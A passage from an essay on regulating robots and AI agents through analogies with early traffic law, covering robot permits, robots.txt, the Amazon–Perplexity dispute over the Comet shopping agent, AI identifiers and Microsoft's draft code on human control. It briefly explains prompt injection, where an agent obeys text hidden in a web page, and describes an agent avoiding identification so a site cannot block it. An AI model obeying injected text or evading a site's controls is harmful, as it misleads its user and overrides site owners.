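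Supervisors in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, found that California had no "comprehensive regulatory framework" for commercial humanoid robots, KQED reported. In August Supervisor Ray Mueller proposed requiring permits, emergency kill switches and a trained human on site at all times, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026). The human on site resembles the attendant Parliament required in 1865. In September the board voted 4–0 for a permit system covering businesses' autonomous robots in places open to workers or the public. Final adoption was still pending when TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) appeared.

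Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, wants such rules to address more than safety. Thomasen (2020), in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, describes fears that robots will commercialise public space, increase surveillance and push aside people who cannot pay for the new services. A similar concern arose in Pleasanton, California, where a resident found in October 2026 that there were almost no limits on the data collected by a fleet of robots surveying hundreds of the city's streets, according to Trujano (2026), in *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*. Requiring the robots to yield to everyone they met would not have resolved that complaint.

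### Must anyone obey a robot?

Mooney reports in *The Power of Police Officers to Give "Lawful Orders"* that forty-four American states make it a crime to disobey a police officer's "lawful orders", and that it is often unclear what makes an order lawful. New York State's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1102* requires people to obey a police officer, a flagperson or any "other person duly empowered to regulate traffic", a list that on an ordinary reading does not include robots.

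The Louisiana State Legislature's *Obedience to police officers, weights and standards police officers, and traffic signs* (1962) imposes a similar duty and a second one, to obey any traffic control device put up under state law. Drivers might therefore have to obey a robot as they would a traffic light, if the authorities had installed it as a traffic control device. The answers in this table apply the wording of the two statutes and are not based on any court ruling.

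| Who or what signals | Must a driver obey? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An officer standing at the junction | Yes, if the order is lawful | Both statutes name police officers |
| A robot repeating the traffic light | Yes | The light already binds the driver |
| A robot contradicting the light | Probably not | It is not a person, and may not be an official device |
| An officer speaking through a robot | Probably | The order is the officer's |

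A robot whose gestures follow the lights, like those in Hangzhou, belongs in the second row. It makes the signal harder to overlook, but unlike an officer, it cannot overrule the light in an emergency. A legislature could give robots that power, but it would then have to decide who was to blame if a robot directed two streams of traffic into a collision.

The same legal difficulty arises when a robot disobeys the police. FindLaw discusses a delivery robot called Dot that ignored officers' orders to leave the scene of a SWAT operation. A person who did that might be charged with obstruction, but the charge requires criminal intent, which a robot lacks. The police would need a way to reach the company, similar to the one California now requires for driverless cars.

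### A sign at the entrance to a website

Most websites have a file called robots.txt, in which the owner tells automated visitors where they may go. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the system in 1994. The owner names a program, or uses an asterisk to mean all programs, and lists the parts of the site to avoid. For example, the line `Disallow: /account/` is a request not to open any page under `/account/`.

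A well-behaved program reads a site's robots.txt file first and follows its rules. If a program ignores them, nothing happens to it, and the site's server still sends it the page. The internet's main standards body adopted the system in 2022, in a standard which states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. To keep a program out, the site's owner needs a barrier such as a password or software that recognises and blocks it.

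The system was also designed for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for uses such as search engines. An agent that opens one page because its user asked for it is harder to classify. If it works inside the user's browser, it clicks the same links and buttons a person would. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that people can then use AI on a site "whether the site wants them to or not".

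### Amazon and Perplexity

The leading dispute over AI agents' access to websites concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can shop on Amazon when a user asks it to. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, receives instructions on where to go next, and follows them in the user's own browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

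Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the line of text that identifies a program to a site. Amazon could have used it to block the assistant. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity in October 2025 that shopping agents must "operate transparently" so that sites can monitor and restrict them. It sued in November, arguing that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying.

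In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The main federal law against hacking punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had entered Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

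The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there. The court also left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service.

That last route may be enough for Amazon. Ropes & Gray recall an earlier case in which the networking site LinkedIn failed to use the hacking law to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles. LinkedIn later won its claim that hiQ had broken its user agreement, and hiQ accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

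On 10 September the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to.

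On access, a website is more like the private road outside the dairy near Droitwich than a highway, because shoppers enter only under a licence. The Ninth Circuit decided the separate question of who was entering. Its answer is almost the reverse of Britain's rule for driverless cars, which holds the company, not the person in the seat, responsible for the driving. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users if Amazon pursues them instead.

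Priority online mostly means having a server handle your request first, which matters when something is scarce. If a site sells 1,000 concert tickets by lottery, and 10,000 fans enter once each while a ticket broker enters 10,000 copies of an agent, the broker can expect about 500 tickets. In 2016 Congress banned using software to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. The ban is one of the few rules that resemble a duty to yield, but it covers only tickets, so other sellers have to set and enforce their own limits.

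Users can normally stop their own agents, and a site can block them, but strangers with no authority over an agent may also be able to redirect it. An agent has to act on some of what it reads and can't always tell who wrote it, so it may mistake text hidden in a web page for an instruction. This trick, known as prompt injection, is similar to stopping a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood.

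### Plates, owners and a way to stop

Walter Arnold's offences in 1896 included failing to display the owner's name and address on his car. Britain has required number plates since 1904. A user-agent string similarly identifies software, but a program can easily send a false one. A digital signature, which a site can check against a published key, is much harder to fake.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information such as its safety certificates and past incidents. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747. Investigators would know whom to ask after something went wrong, and anyone dealing with a faulty agent would know whom to contact to shut it down.

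Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task.

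The person Nadella wants authorised to stop an agent would presumably work for the organisation using it. In 1865, by contrast, anyone with a horse could stop a steam engine, whoever owned it. A shopkeeper whose site an agent is overloading, or someone it keeps emailing, has no such power under Microsoft's proposals and would have to find a person who can stop it.

### The argument from traffic

Several people have compared AI agents or robots with older things. Thomasen considers drones, driverless cars and delivery robots together. Woo, Whittington and Arkin, in *Urban Robotics*, argue that cities are the best places to experiment with robots and should have the power to regulate them. Chan and colleagues use aircraft. Amazon has compared shopping agents both to burglars and to delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. None of them is the source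 of the longer argument from traffic history, which runs as follows:

1. New machines came onto the roads before anyone knew how much harm they would do.
2. Legislators seldom kept them out for good. They usually let them in on conditions.
3. Conditions that made a machine nearly useless, such as the man walking in front, did not last. Those that helped strangers to notice a machine, trace its owner or have it stopped mostly did.
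4. AI agents put strangers in a similar position, because the person responsible for the machine is often somewhere else.
5. Governments should therefore admit agents on condition that strangers can recognise them, find out who answers for them and get them stopped.

The third step is weaker than it looks. The rule that let people with horses stop a car fell out of use because the horses disappeared, and a rule can last for a century without preventing much harm. Conditions can also be imposed on the people who were there first. In Los Angeles, the rules that lasted limited where pedestrians could cross. The history supports setting conditions early, before people have adapted to the machines, but conditions set early may still be unfair.

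The fourth step attracts most of the objections. A car is expensive and can be in only one place, so a plate identifies something that lasts, but someone can start ten thousand copies of an agent and delete them all an hour later. One reply is to count owners instead of copies. If the ticket site allows one entry for each verified buyer, the other 9,999 copies gain the broker nothing. This depends on how well the site checks buyers, since a broker who can invent identities can still enter many times.

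Agents' tasks are also open-ended. A car mainly moves, and traffic rules need not depend on the purpose of the trip. An agent might send money, sign a contract and write to a stranger within a minute, and stopping it halfway can make things worse. If an agent changing a traveller's flight is stopped after cancelling the old booking, the traveller has no seat. Stopping a vehicle can cause similar but milder problems, as the robot on the curb ramp and the robotaxi in front of a fire engine show. Designers can reduce the risk by having an agent book the new seat first and ask its user before any step it cannot reverse. These precautions are sensible for purchases, but they require someone to list the dangerous steps in advance, and nobody can list them all for a general-purpose agent.

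An owner can hide far more easily online than on a road. Anyone can run a freely available model on a home computer, possibly in another country, and leave off the identifier. Identifiers could still be useful, as number plates are despite hit-and-run drivers. Sites could turn away agents without identification, and a purchase can usually be traced to a person through the payment and delivery address. Reading pages or posting comments is much harder to trace. A site that tried to trace these activities too might start demanding identification from everyone, since it cannot otherwise tell an unmarked agent from a human. Pilots raised a related objection to broadcasting their positions, and people who read about an illness or a political cause online have at least as good a reason to want privacy.

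The most serious objection is that highway law rests on a public right to pass, and the public has no such right on most websites. Chief Justice Cooley could tell horse owners to make room because the road belonged to neither side. Judge Milan Smith sounded much like Cooley when he wrote that banning Perplexity's assistant would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", but he was writing about an online shop, whose owner can still set its own rules.

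Turnpikes are a partial precedent for regulating agents' access to online shops. Some turnpike trustees had tried to keep steam coaches off their roads. Parliament left the trustees in charge, but in 1861 it regulated the tolls they could charge for engines. A legislature could similarly require a dominant online shop to admit agents that identify themselves and behave, while letting it block those that overload its servers or steal passwords. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it offers its own shopping assistant and complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

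The case for such a rule is much weaker for a small forum or a charity's website. Its owner may have good reasons to want only human visitors, and gains nothing by excluding a rival. Goldman thinks it would be dangerous to enforce every owner's wishes, because people could then incur serious legal liability just by visiting a site without checking its terms. But he also thinks it would be dangerous to ignore those wishes, because owners need to be able to repel hostile attacks.
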